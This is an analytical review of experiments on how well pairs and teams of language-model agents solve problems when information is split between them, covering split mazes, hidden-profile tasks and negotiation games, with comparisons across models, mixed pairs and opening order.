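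The solo agent also gets its review step. Davidson and colleagues describe this as a chance to improve the solution, and Sun and colleagues defend it because a conversation gives the pair several chances to revise. When Sun and colleagues removed the step, GPT-4o-mini's average solo score over all 32 tasks fell only from 0.575 to 0.569. The step made almost no difference to GPT-5's score, but it added 0.046 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

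The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came entirely from spatial path tasks, where the model retraced its route and deleted invalid detours. If the 0.046 is an average over all 32 tasks, the gain on the eleven spatial ones must have averaged about 0.13, which is large enough to matter in a maze task. Sun and colleagues argue that removing the review would, if anything, widen the measured loss, but this seems backwards, since a lower solo score makes the loss smaller.

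A fairer comparison would let pairs and lone agents review their routes in the same way. A pair could discuss the maze, propose a complete route and check it once before submitting. The existing rules prevent this because each move takes effect as soon as both agents accept it. A lone agent that spots a wall on its fourth step can rewrite the whole route, but a pair loses if it spots the wall only after agreeing to enter it.

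### A control for the partner

The last point applies to the experiment as a whole. Between the solo-distributed and paired conditions, a model gains a partner, loses sight of half the maze and has to commit to one move at a time. The drop between the two conditions combines all three changes. Two further conditions would separate them:

| Arrangement | What each agent sees | Partner | Route chosen | Tested by Davidson and colleagues |
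|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-distributed | Both half-maps | No | All at once | Yes |
| Solo, move by move | Both half-maps | No | One move per turn | No |
| Pair with both maps | Both half-maps | Yes | One agreed move per turn | No |
| Same-model pair | One half-map | Yes | One agreed move per turn | Yes |

In the move-by-move condition, one agent would choose a step, receive an automatic message telling it to continue, and choose the next. It would have the same turn limit and closing phrase as a pair, and no review at the end. Any drop in performance from the solo-distributed condition would show how much the model loses by committing to moves one at a time. Adding a partner that also sees both half-maps would then show how much having to reach agreement lowers performance, and hiding half the maze from each agent would show how much having to exchange information lowers it further.

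Suppose a model scored 0.90, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40 in the four conditions, from top to bottom. The existing experiment would show only a drop of 0.50 between solo-distributed and paired work. The extra conditions would show that 0.20 of that came from the move-by-move format, 0.05 from needing a partner's agreement and 0.25 from the hidden cells. A developer could see that this model would gain very little from better agreement and much more from sharing its map or planning ahead. These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from the published conditions.

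The move-by-move format may not explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 pairs followed the same rules and lost almost nothing. Weaker pairs also did better under those rules when a stronger model wrote only their opening messages. Most of Sun and colleagues' tasks require a set of answers or a schedule rather than moves through a grid, yet their pairs still lost more than a quarter of their solo score on average. But losses were largest on spatial tasks, where one bad step spoils everything after it. The format could well account for a substantial part of the gap in the maze, particularly for weaker models that struggle to track their position.

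## Split-information experiments beyond the maze

The maze experiment would be a poor guide to agents that compare calendars or stock lists if most of the loss came from moving step by step through a grid. Researchers have now split information between agents in many other kinds of problem. Most of these experiments show a loss, ranging from almost nothing to more than half of the solo score. Some also include a control that the maze study lacked, in which agents have partners but each agent sees all the information.

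### Thirty-two tasks in three families

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 32 tasks, including the maze. All the tasks follow four design rules. An agent given the whole problem should almost always solve it. Neither agent's share of the information may be enough to work out the answer. A program must be able to check the answer. The content must also allow several equally good descriptions, as it does in the maze.

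Eleven of the tasks are spatial. In most of these, the agents must find a route through a grid, sometimes with one-way streets, terrain of varying difficulty or a third dimension. In relational tasks, the agents answer questions about networks. One uses a family tree in which each link between parent and child appears in only one agent's share, so tracing someone's great-grandmother may take links from both. In constraint tasks, the agents must find an arrangement that meets a set of conditions. They may have to schedule events when each knows the free hours of only half the participants, or solve a logic puzzle by using clues about nationalities and drinks to work out who lives in which house.

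Sun and colleagues gave every task to 11 models from seven providers. Pairs of the same model scored 44.3% lower than that model did alone on spatial tasks, 23.6% lower on relational tasks and 15.3% lower on constraint tasks. All 11 models had their largest drop on spatial tasks and their smallest on constraint tasks. The drop therefore also occurs outside mazes, although it is largest on the tasks that most resemble them.

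Part of this order probably comes from the scoring. In most of the spatial tasks, a route earns credit only up to its first invalid step, while many relational tasks score each question separately. A pair that gets each step or question wrong 10% of the time would lose 10% of the credit on eight separate questions but 36% on an eight-step route. So pairs could misunderstand each other equally often in both families and still lose more credit on the routes.

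The spatial tasks also fit the first design rule least well. Averaged over the 11 models, a lone agent with the whole problem scored 0.897 on relational tasks, 0.867 on constraint tasks and 0.748 on spatial tasks. Sun and colleagues warn that when solo scores are low, the difference between solo and paired scores reflects weak problem-solving as well as weak collaboration. The losses of 15% and 24% are therefore probably better estimates of how much splitting the information between two agents lowers scores than the 44% loss on spatial tasks.

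### Merging two views and passing them on

The solo-distributed control, in which one agent receives both shares, gives the following average scores:

| Family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both shares | Same-model pair | Part of the loss that appears only in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 85% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 86% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 80% |

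On spatial tasks, for example, a lone agent's score fell by 0.049 when it had to merge the two shares itself, and by another 0.273 when two agents held one share each. For every model, the second drop was three to ten times larger than the first. Models can therefore reason from two incomplete descriptions, at least when they can see both, so an inability to do this does not explain the second drop.

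The control does not show what goes wrong between two agents. A lone agent reads both shares word for word, but a paired agent knows only what its partner typed about its partner's share. If the partner leaves out a wall or reports it in the wrong place, careful merging will not fix the error. The lone agent also has to reconcile the two partial descriptions, but it can choose one notation for both, while two agents have to agree on one through messages or at least notice when their notations differ.

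Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how models behave in conversation rather than a limit on what they can do. That seems right for merging, but the control does not test whether models can describe a map accurately and sufficiently to someone who cannot see it. It also does not show that a partner would do harm if both agents could see the whole problem. The 80–86% covers everything that changes when information has to pass through a conversation.

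### Facts that nobody knows are missing

In a split maze, question marks show each agent which cells it cannot see. Members of real teams often have no such sign that a colleague knows something they don't. Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1980s with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which a group must choose between several options. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and each member also knows a fact that nobody else does. The group can identify the right option only by pooling what its members know.

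*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four village leaders have to decide where to evacuate. All four know that a nearby city has hotels stocked with supplies, that a town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a school on a hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the city, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Neither the bridge nor the tunnel is a viable route, which leaves the hill, but no leader can work that out alone.

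Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. They kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. They added three tasks of their own and five from earlier studies of people. Most tasks have four agents, who speak in turn and then vote. The agents aren't told that their facts differ, and their instructions limit each message to one or two sentences.

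Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. When the facts were divided among a group, only 30.1% of votes after discussion were correct. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single copy that had all the facts. Groups of GPT-5-nano gained nothing from discussion.

People do badly at this too. Li and colleagues recruited 96 people online and put them in chat groups of four to try three of the tasks:

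| | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

After talking, people recovered nearly two thirds of the accuracy they had with all the facts, and GPT-4.1 recovered about a third. Three tasks and one model are weak evidence for comparing people with machines, but the human result shows that the loss on these tasks is not unique to language models.

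The loss is much larger than the 15% on constraint puzzles, probably in part because of two features of the design. The shared facts point to a wrong answer, so a group that discusses only those facts will agree on it. Messages are also limited in length, so each agent must choose which facts to mention without knowing which ones the others lack. A warning that others might hold different information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 37% on the same three tasks, only half of its accuracy with full information. Larger groups gained less from discussion. GPT-4.1 improved by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes and each extra agent added another private fact to find.

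The newest models tested in HiddenBench's latest version are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, which adapts some HiddenBench tasks for a broader benchmark of teamwork. They place the model under test in a small team. One teammate follows a script and has the deciding fact, but does not recognize that it matters. The other teammates are live models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B), each with its own private facts. A task counts only if the model under test can solve it alone when given all the facts.

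On tasks about sharing and seeking information, five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the tests on average. Gemini 4 Argon did best at 94%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 74%. Seven models with downloadable weights averaged 30%, and the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 52%. The leading models of late 2026 thus usually find the missing fact. Their 88% is not directly comparable with the 30% on HiddenBench, because the tests differ. In HiddenBench every member of the group may fail to ask, whereas Wu and colleagues test one member at a time, with a teammate scripted to release the fact in response to the right kind of message.

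### Giving every agent the full view

If partners themselves cause the loss, it should remain when each agent can see everything. Li and colleagues came close to testing this by putting all of each agent's information into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. Discussion did little harm once the agents had shared all their facts, but a hidden-profile task is easy at that point because the facts leave only one possible answer.

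*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets problems that stay difficult after the agents have shared what they know. In its menu tasks, two agents choose dishes for two guests from a limited stock of ingredients, and each agent sees about half of the stock. In the numeric version, each agent also sees how much one guest values every dish. In the semantic version, each has incomplete written profiles of both guests, with details such as allergies and favourite cuisines. The score is the agreed menu's value as a percentage of the best possible menu's value, and a menu that exceeds the stock of any ingredient scores zero. For comparison, a "centralised" agent receives both observations already merged and answers once.

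Without outside tools, two copies of GPT-5.1 scored 95.6 on the numeric task, close to the centralised agent's 96.7. On the semantic task they scored 55.95, compared with the centralised agent's 90.7. The ingredients seem to explain this gap better than the vaguer information about the guests does. GPT-5.1 pairs ended with a valid menu in every numeric run but in only 60% of the semantic runs. Their valid semantic menus averaged about 93, slightly above the centralised agent's score, though these may have been the easier cases.

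Misjudging a guest's tastes cannot make a menu invalid, and both versions present the stock in the same form. One possible explanation is that the agents used up their six rounds of discussion on the guests and neglected the stock. GPT-5.1 did overestimate 47% of the ingredient quantities in the semantic task, compared with 36% in the other version. Across all the models, however, such overestimates explained only about 4% of the variation in how much the models lost on the semantic task.

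The loss on the numeric task is also small only for strong models. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 on this task as a centralised agent and 12.1 in a pair. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so the same models may do better in normal use.

A third task has a leader and two workers divide ten jobs among themselves. Each agent knows its own resources and sees only part of the team's shared resources, and the leader makes the final decision. Here Wang and colleagues added the condition that the maze experiment lacked, by giving every agent the complete merged information before the usual discussion. Four models took part, again without tools:

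| Model | Team with partial views | One agent with the full view | Team with full views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

In this task, every model scored highest in a team with full views. Partial views lowered scores by 5 to 34 points, but GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini still scored higher in a team with partial views than alone with full views.

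A weak solo control may explain some of that advantage. In one printed case, the centralised agent worked out that a set of jobs would exceed a worker's time limit but assigned them to that worker anyway. On the same problem, agents in a team rejected plans that overloaded them. The centralised agent answers once and cannot review its plan, unlike the lone agents in the maze experiment and the 32-task suite. A second look might have helped it as much as partners did. But the comparison between the two kinds of team does not depend on the solo control, and there all four models did clearly worse with partial views.

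### Partners with goals of their own

Shared information does not always close the gap. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy materials such as wood, stone and gold from a common supply over four rounds. Each agent earns points from private projects that need particular combinations of materials. The agents can send up to five messages each before submitting their purchases separately. If their combined order exceeds the supply of any material, neither earns anything.

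Yao and colleagues built the solo control into their choice of scenarios. They kept only those in which every model they tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) found the best joint division on its first attempt when working alone with full information. When a pair fails, it therefore fails on a problem that both models can solve alone.

This may not be a failure to communicate, though, because the instructions tell each agent to maximise its own reward. In some scenarios the best joint division requires one agent to give something up, and a pair can miss it because neither will. The scenarios most like the other experiments let both agents get their own best result at the same time. Even in these, same-model pairs reached the best division in 87% of rounds for GPT-5 mini, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 44% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Exchanging messages clearly helped, since same-model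 pairs averaged 70% with messages and 40% without.

Pairing different models made no consistent difference in these compatible scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached the best division in 91% of rounds, more often than either model did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in 53%, compared with an average of 62% when each was paired with a copy of itself.

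In pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, Yao and colleagues then showed each agent the other's projects before the conversation began. Across all levels of conflict, the share of rounds with an excessive order fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the pairs earned 85.3% of the best possible joint reward, up from 79.6%. But the pairs found the best division no more often than before, in 50.0% of rounds compared with 52.9%. The rate also fell slightly in scenarios without conflict, from 69.4% to 64.4%.

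This differs from the job-allocation result, perhaps because of how decisions take effect. In that task a leader's final plan binds the whole team, whereas here each agent places its own order after the discussion and can depart from the agreement. A language model that labelled the transcripts found abandoned agreements in about 14% of rounds, whether or not the agents could see each other's projects. Pairs with full information also settled on a plan early and were about twice as likely to repeat a plan they could have improved.

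The test may also have left important information hidden. In a further 12 games that also revealed each agent's reward function, pairs found the best division in 64.6% of rounds. Twelve games are too few to settle whether missing information was a problem, but they make it risky to rule it out.

### Scores without a solo control

Agents from different companies will often have to cooperate without telling each other everything. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a restriction in a scheduling task, where five agents look for a 20-minute slot that suits them all but must not reveal their complete calendars. In a reasoning task, two agents each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question. In a third task, a game, four to eight agents collect resources on a grid. Each sees only the cells around it and can send messages to individual teammates.

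The main results include no single agent with all the information, so we cannot tell how much of the apparent shortfall comes from splitting it. In free conversation, scheduling teams found a workable slot in between 1% and 22.5% of cases, depending on the model. In the reasoning task, pairs averaged between 26 and 56 out of 100 on a score that measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A score of 56 could also reflect hard questions or correct answers worded differently.

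The scheduling results are another reason for caution. The basic agents worked from their own calendars and only the recent part of the conversation. When Chu and colleagues gave Qwen-Plus agents an organised record of their availability and of the slots the team had already rejected, their success rate rose from 13.5% to 40%. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from misreading a long calendar or forgetting earlier messages, which a lone agent could also have done.

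The game depends less on shared information than the other tasks do. Agents that remembered what they had seen but could not send messages scored 83–86% of what the same model scored with the best messaging arrangement. An agent can collect a good deal within its own field of view, whereas neither agent can finish a task in the 32-task suite using only its own share of the information.

### Comparing the designs

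The table gives losses as a share of the solo score, where the experiment allows it.

| Experiment | What is hidden | Who may speak | Solo control | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Half of each puzzle | Both agents, up to 50 exchanges | Whole problem, and both shares | 44% spatial, 24% relational, 15% constraint |
| Li and colleagues | One or more facts per agent, without warning | All agents in turn, one or two sentences each | All the facts | 63% on average |
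| Wu and colleagues | The deciding fact and the partners' private facts | The whole team, including a scripted teammate | All the facts; only solved tasks count | 12% for flagship models, 70% for open-weight ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Stock, preferences or resources | All agents, up to six rounds | Merged information, one answer | GPT-5.1: 1% numeric menu, 38% semantic menu, 12% job allocation |
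| Yao and colleagues | The partner's projects | Both agents, five messages each | Full information; only solved scenarios count | Same-model pairs miss the best division in 30% of rounds without conflict |
| Chu and colleagues | Evidence, calendars or distant cells | Everyone, or one teammate at a time in the game | None in the main results | Unknown |

The figures come from different models and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. In one study, GPT-5.1's figures range from 1% to 38% with the same agent design.

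Most of this evidence does not bear directly on independently built agents. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues formed every team from copies of a single model. The members of HiddenBench's "heterogeneous" groups differ only in whether their instructions tell them to dissent. Sun and colleagues also used same-model pairs for their family results and solo-distributed control, but they ran three mixed pairings separately.

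Yao and colleagues tested every pairing of three models from three developers, including each model with itself, so their game can show what changes when the partner comes from another developer. Wu and colleagues also used partners from several developers, but they never teamed a model with copies of itself, and a script controlled the teammate whose knowledge decided the answer. Their scores show whether a model can work with unfamiliar partners, but not whether it would do better with copies of itself.

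## Results by model family and in mixed pairs

A company whose agent will work with other companies' agents needs to know which models collaborate well and how much the partner matters. The split-map maze study and the 32-task suite both report scores for individual models and for mixed pairs. Scores differ very widely between models, but the effects of pairing particular models are smaller and less consistent.

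### Same-model pairs in the maze

The 32 models in the maze study were released in 2024 and 2025, with the newest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. The table gives the scores that Davidson and colleagues report for same-model pairs from four developers on 6×6 mazes. The weighted outcome gives credit for partial progress, while the success rate counts only complete routes.

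| Developer | Model | Weighted outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| | o3 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| | Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| | Grok-3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
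| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A model's developer is a poor predictor of its score. The best model from each of four developers has a weighted outcome of at least 0.84, but OpenAI's models range from 0.99 down to 0.38. Cohere's three models have weighted outcomes between 0.16 and 0.38 and almost no complete routes, although two of them sometimes ended runs too early.

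Some rankings depend on the choice of score. Pairs of o3 have a higher weighted outcome than pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1, but they solve fewer mazes. Grading errors may explain part of this, because grading models disagreed more about o3's transcripts than about most others.

### Small models and distilled models

Developers often make a small model by *distillation*, training it to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that distillation harms collaboration in particular, pointing to the drops from GPT-5 to GPT-5-nano and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They suspect that distilled models lose more than rare knowledge. A habit such as asking a partner which number is the row could disappear without affecting the model's score on ordinary tests.

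Davidson and colleagues' own labels give this idea only mixed support. Using public information, they classify 12 of the 32 models as distilled. These include GPT-5-mini, whose pairs score 0.86, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose pairs do much better than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, three models they don't count as distilled. Size also complicates the comparison, since GPT-5-nano is both distilled and far smaller than GPT-5.

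Grok-3-mini helps a little to separate the effects of size and distillation. xAI reportedly built it as a small model instead of distilling it, and its pairs score 0.90, against 0.41 for the larger Grok-3. Small size alone therefore doesn't make a model a bad partner. But Grok-3-mini also reasons before it replies, which the standard Grok-3 does not, and Davidson and colleagues found that reasoning models generally did better. Reasoning doesn't guarantee success, though, since GPT-5-nano also reasons and its pairs almost always fail. A convincing test of distillation would compare a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size that does the same amount of reasoning.

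### Larger mazes

GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on 6×6 mazes, which makes a loss hard to see, so Davidson and colleagues also tested pairs of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes. GPT-5's scores barely fell, while those of the other four fell considerably. On a 10×10 grid, each agent sees about 50 cells that its partner cannot, compared with 18 on a 6×6 grid, so the agents have much more to describe and more chance of making an error.

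Some of the fall occurs even without a partner, since most models did much worse on grids larger than 6×6 when one agent held both half-maps. A single copy of o3 still did very well on grids of up to 12×12, but pairs of o3 deteriorated at 8×8 and 10×10, so most of their extra loss probably comes from having to share the map and agree on each move. An agent may therefore work well with a copy of itself on a small problem but not on a larger one that it could still solve alone.

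### The ordering across 11 models

Sun and colleagues found a similar spread on their 32 tasks. In same-model pairs, the weakest of the 11 models lost about half their solo score. GPT-5 lost 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8%, falling from 0.945 to 0.869. The three models with the largest losses came from three different families, so one developer's training methods cannot explain the pattern.

The paper describes the loss as falling steadily with capability, without exception. This is probably right as a broad trend, but the evidence for "without exception" is weaker than it seems, because the chart ranks the models by their average loss, which guarantees that the losses appear in order. A fairer test would rank the models by a separate measure, such as their solo scores, and check whether the losses followed the same order.

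How often conversations ran out of turns is a rough check. Pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the limit of 50 exchanges in 14% of runs and pairs of GPT-4o-mini in 10%, while pairs of GPT-5 never did. The order is not perfect, since pairs of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024, reached the limit in only 0.6% of runs, compared with 5% for pairs of GPT-5-nano.

Newer models did not always score higher, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, averaged 0.802 in same-model pairs, below GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Its weakness in pairs did not extend to every kind of task, however. On constraint puzzles, pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one copy working alone, as did pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

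### Evidence from 2026 models

Most of these models are well behind the best available in late 2026. Shi and colleagues tested two newer ones, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 6×6 split mazes with the same density of walls. In the version where agents could write whatever they liked, as in the original study, pairs of GPT-5.4-nano solved almost none of the mazes, although a single copy solved more than 85% of them when it could see the whole map. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini also scored close to zero, much as they had in the original study.

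Shi and colleagues changed the rules in ways that make the task harder, which complicates comparing their result with GPT-5-nano's similar failure a model generation earlier. The agents exchange four messages about each move, and the agent that writes last decides it. Each agent sees only its own half-map, the moves so far and its partner's latest message. An agent that learns about ten cells at the start therefore loses that information a few messages later unless one of them repeats it. Every maze also has only one correct route, and a single wrong move ends the run. The near-zero score may therefore be due as much to missing memory as to poor communication.

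Shi and colleagues ran the free-message version only with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, so how a large 2026 model would do is unknown. The flagship models that usually found the missing fact in Wu and colleagues' teamwork tests would probably do much better, but those tests had no maze. GPT-5, a 2025 model, nearly eliminated the loss on small mazes, and the leading models of late 2026 are unlikely to do worse under the original rules.

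### Strong models with weak partners

Davidson and colleagues ran each mixed pair at least 50 times with each model opening the conversation. The margins of error are therefore fairly wide, up to 14 percentage points either way for a success rate near one half.

The paper's clearest example pairs o3 with GPT-4.1-mini. When each model is paired with itself, o3 has a weighted outcome of 0.88 and GPT-4.1-mini has 0.39, so the midpoint is 0.635. The mixed pair reaches 0.77 when o3 opens, much closer to o3's own score, and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini opens, slightly below the midpoint. The success rates follow the same pattern, at 0.52 when o3 opens and 0.31 when GPT-4.1-mini opens, with a midpoint of 0.335.

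When o3 is paired with GPT-4.1-mini, it cannot bring the pair up to its own level. Davidson and colleagues find this surprising because o3 can veto any bad move, but it can veto only the moves it can identify as bad. Half of the cells are hidden from o3, and for those it depends on GPT-4.1-mini's reports. If GPT-4.1-mini misreads a wall as an open cell, o3 has no basis for vetoing a move into it.

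Mixed pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1-mini succeed in about 42% of runs, averaged over who opens, which is close to the rate expected if only one agent has to do its part correctly. Suppose each model does its part correctly with some fixed probability. If both agents must do so, a same-model success rate (66% for o3, 1% for GPT-4.1-mini) is the square of that probability, and a mixed pair should succeed in $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.01}$, or about 8%, of runs. If one agent is enough, a pair fails only when both agents fail, so the mixed failure rate should be $\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.99}$, or 58%, which leaves a success rate of 42%.

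This doesn't hold for every pair. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same calculations predict 17% if both agents must do their part and 50% if one is enough. The actual average is 35%, below the midpoint of 39%. Davidson and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes short messages, which are enough for a copy of itself but seem to leave weaker partners without the information they need. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker but wordier model, does better with Flash-Lite, succeeding in 46% of runs on average.

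Sun and colleagues tested three strong models with the same weak partner, GPT-4.1-nano, on all 32 tasks:

| Strong model | Same-model pair | With GPT-4.1-nano, strong model opens | With GPT-4.1-nano, weak model opens | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 | 0.58 |

Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano score only 0.352, so a strong partner roughly doubles the score. Sun and colleagues conclude that mixed pairs are "pulled toward the stronger member", and every score in the table is above the midpoint.

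However, the strong model's own ability makes little difference. The three pairs average between 0.72 and 0.73, even though the strong models range from 0.80 to 0.93 when paired with copies of themselves. GPT-5's advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro disappears when either works with GPT-4.1-nano. This suggests that the weak partner limits the pair's results no matter how good the strong partner is, perhaps because some of the weak partner's reports are wrong or missing. A company whose customers use weak agents might therefore improve joint results very little by replacing a good model with a better one.

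The maze results give less support to the idea that mixed pairs generally score closer to the stronger model. Davidson and colleagues' tables contain 33 mixed pairs with results for both openers. Averaged over which model opens, 16 pairs have a weighted outcome above the midpoint and 17 fall below it, some by very small margins. It seems to matter whether the pair contains a model that is good at this task. Of the 19 pairs with a model that scores at least 0.84 with its own copy, 12 are above the midpoint, compared with 4 of the other 14. Sun and colleagues used a strong model in every mixed pair, which may be why all of their pairs scored above the midpoint.

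### Who opens the conversation

The maze pairs usually do better when the stronger model writes first. On weighted outcome, 25 of the 33 pairs score higher in that order, 6 score lower and 2 score the same. Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent, but they are not, because a few models appear in many of them.

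Which model opens makes the largest difference when Grok-3-mini is paired with GPT-4.1-mini. The pair scores 0.74 when Grok-3-mini opens and 0.42 when GPT-4.1-mini does, and the success rate falls from 0.63 to 0.18. The opening message may matter because it can settle how the agents describe the maze. In one printed example, o3 opens by listing its half-map with numbered rows and columns, then asks about the two hidden cells next to the start. GPT-4.1-mini opens by describing only the cells next to the start. Its partner can still introduce coordinates later, but stronger models sometimes copy the weaker model's style.

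Gemini 2.5 Pro is again an exception. It scores 0.77 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Pro opens and 0.85 when Flash opens, and it also does slightly better with Flash-Lite when Flash-Lite opens. This fits the idea that the content of the opening message matters more than the strength of the model that writes it, but the differences could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues found hardly any benefit from having the strong model go first. The order made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and GPT-5 did worse by 0.05 when it went first. With 50 runs on each of 32 tasks, that gap is probably too large to be chance. Order might matter mainly in mazes, where the agents need a notation for positions before they can do anything else, while a schedule or a logic puzzle already comes with names for most of its parts. Separate results for the spatial tasks would help test this,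 but Sun and colleagues report only averages across the whole suite.

The maze finding is still useful to someone deploying an agent. If one agent is known to be stronger, letting it write first takes little effort, is unlikely to hurt much and may help a lot. But organisations may not be able to tell in advance which agent is stronger, or control which one starts.

### Can a mixed pair do worse than either model with itself?

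If mixing models adds a loss of its own, some pairs should do worse than both members do with their own copies. Davidson and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-mini as an example:

| Pair | Weighted outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Mixed, Flash-Lite opens | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Mixed, GPT-4.1-mini opens | 0.28 | 0.07 |

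The mixed pair has a lower weighted outcome than both same-model pairs, whichever model opens, but a higher success rate than both. This could happen if the mixed pair finishes a few more mazes but goes wrong earlier in the ones it fails. All the success rates are so low that a few runs could change their order, and the margin of error on each mixed weighted outcome is 0.06 or 0.07. These results are therefore weak evidence that the two models are incompatible.

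Grok-3 with GPT-4.1-mini looks like better evidence that a mixed pair can do worse than two copies of either model. When GPT-4.1-mini opens, the pair's weighted outcome is 0.16, compared with 0.41 for two copies of Grok-3 and 0.39 for two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a gap too large to dismiss as chance. The pair also never reaches the goal in 50 attempts, but this is weaker evidence because two copies of GPT-4.1-mini succeed in only 1% of runs, so a pair that was just as good would probably have no successes either.

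When Grok-3 opens instead, the same two models have a weighted outcome of 0.42 and a success rate of 0.26, twice the rate of Grok-3 paired with a copy of itself. The mixed pair therefore does worse than both same-model pairs when GPT-4.1-mini opens, and at least as well when Grok-3 opens. If the only problem were that the two models could not understand each other, the opener should not matter this much. Grok-3 seems to respond badly to the way GPT-4.1-mini opens the conversation.

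Such cases are uncommon in the maze data. Either model can open in each of the 33 mixed pairs, which gives 66 combinations. Ten of these have a lower weighted outcome than both corresponding same-model pairs, many by only a few hundredths. Only three of the ten also have a lower success rate: the Grok-3 case, and o3 with GPT-5-mini with either model opening.

Both models in this last pair are strong. Each solves about two thirds of the mazes with a copy of itself, but together they solve 54% when GPT-5-mini opens and 59% when o3 does. Across both orders combined, the shortfall is about 10 percentage points, slightly more than the margin of error. The cause could be a real clash of habits, or it could be grading, since the graders disagreed about o3 more than about most models and the scoring program failed to recognise a notation used by the closely related GPT-5. This is the clearest case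 of a mixed pair doing worse in both orders, and independent development by different companies cannot explain it, because both models come from OpenAI.

### Claude Sonnet 4 and its partners

Claude Sonnet 4 seems to do better with other models than with itself. Two copies of it have a weighted outcome of 0.48. Its pairs with Grok-3-mini score 0.90 when Grok-3-mini opens and 0.76 when Claude Sonnet 4 opens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the corresponding scores are 0.86 and 0.68. Most models would gain from such strong partners, but the pair with Flash also beats two copies of Flash (0.76) when Flash opens, which is more unusual. When GPT-4.1 opens, its pair with Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.61, slightly above the 0.55 for two copies of GPT-4.1.

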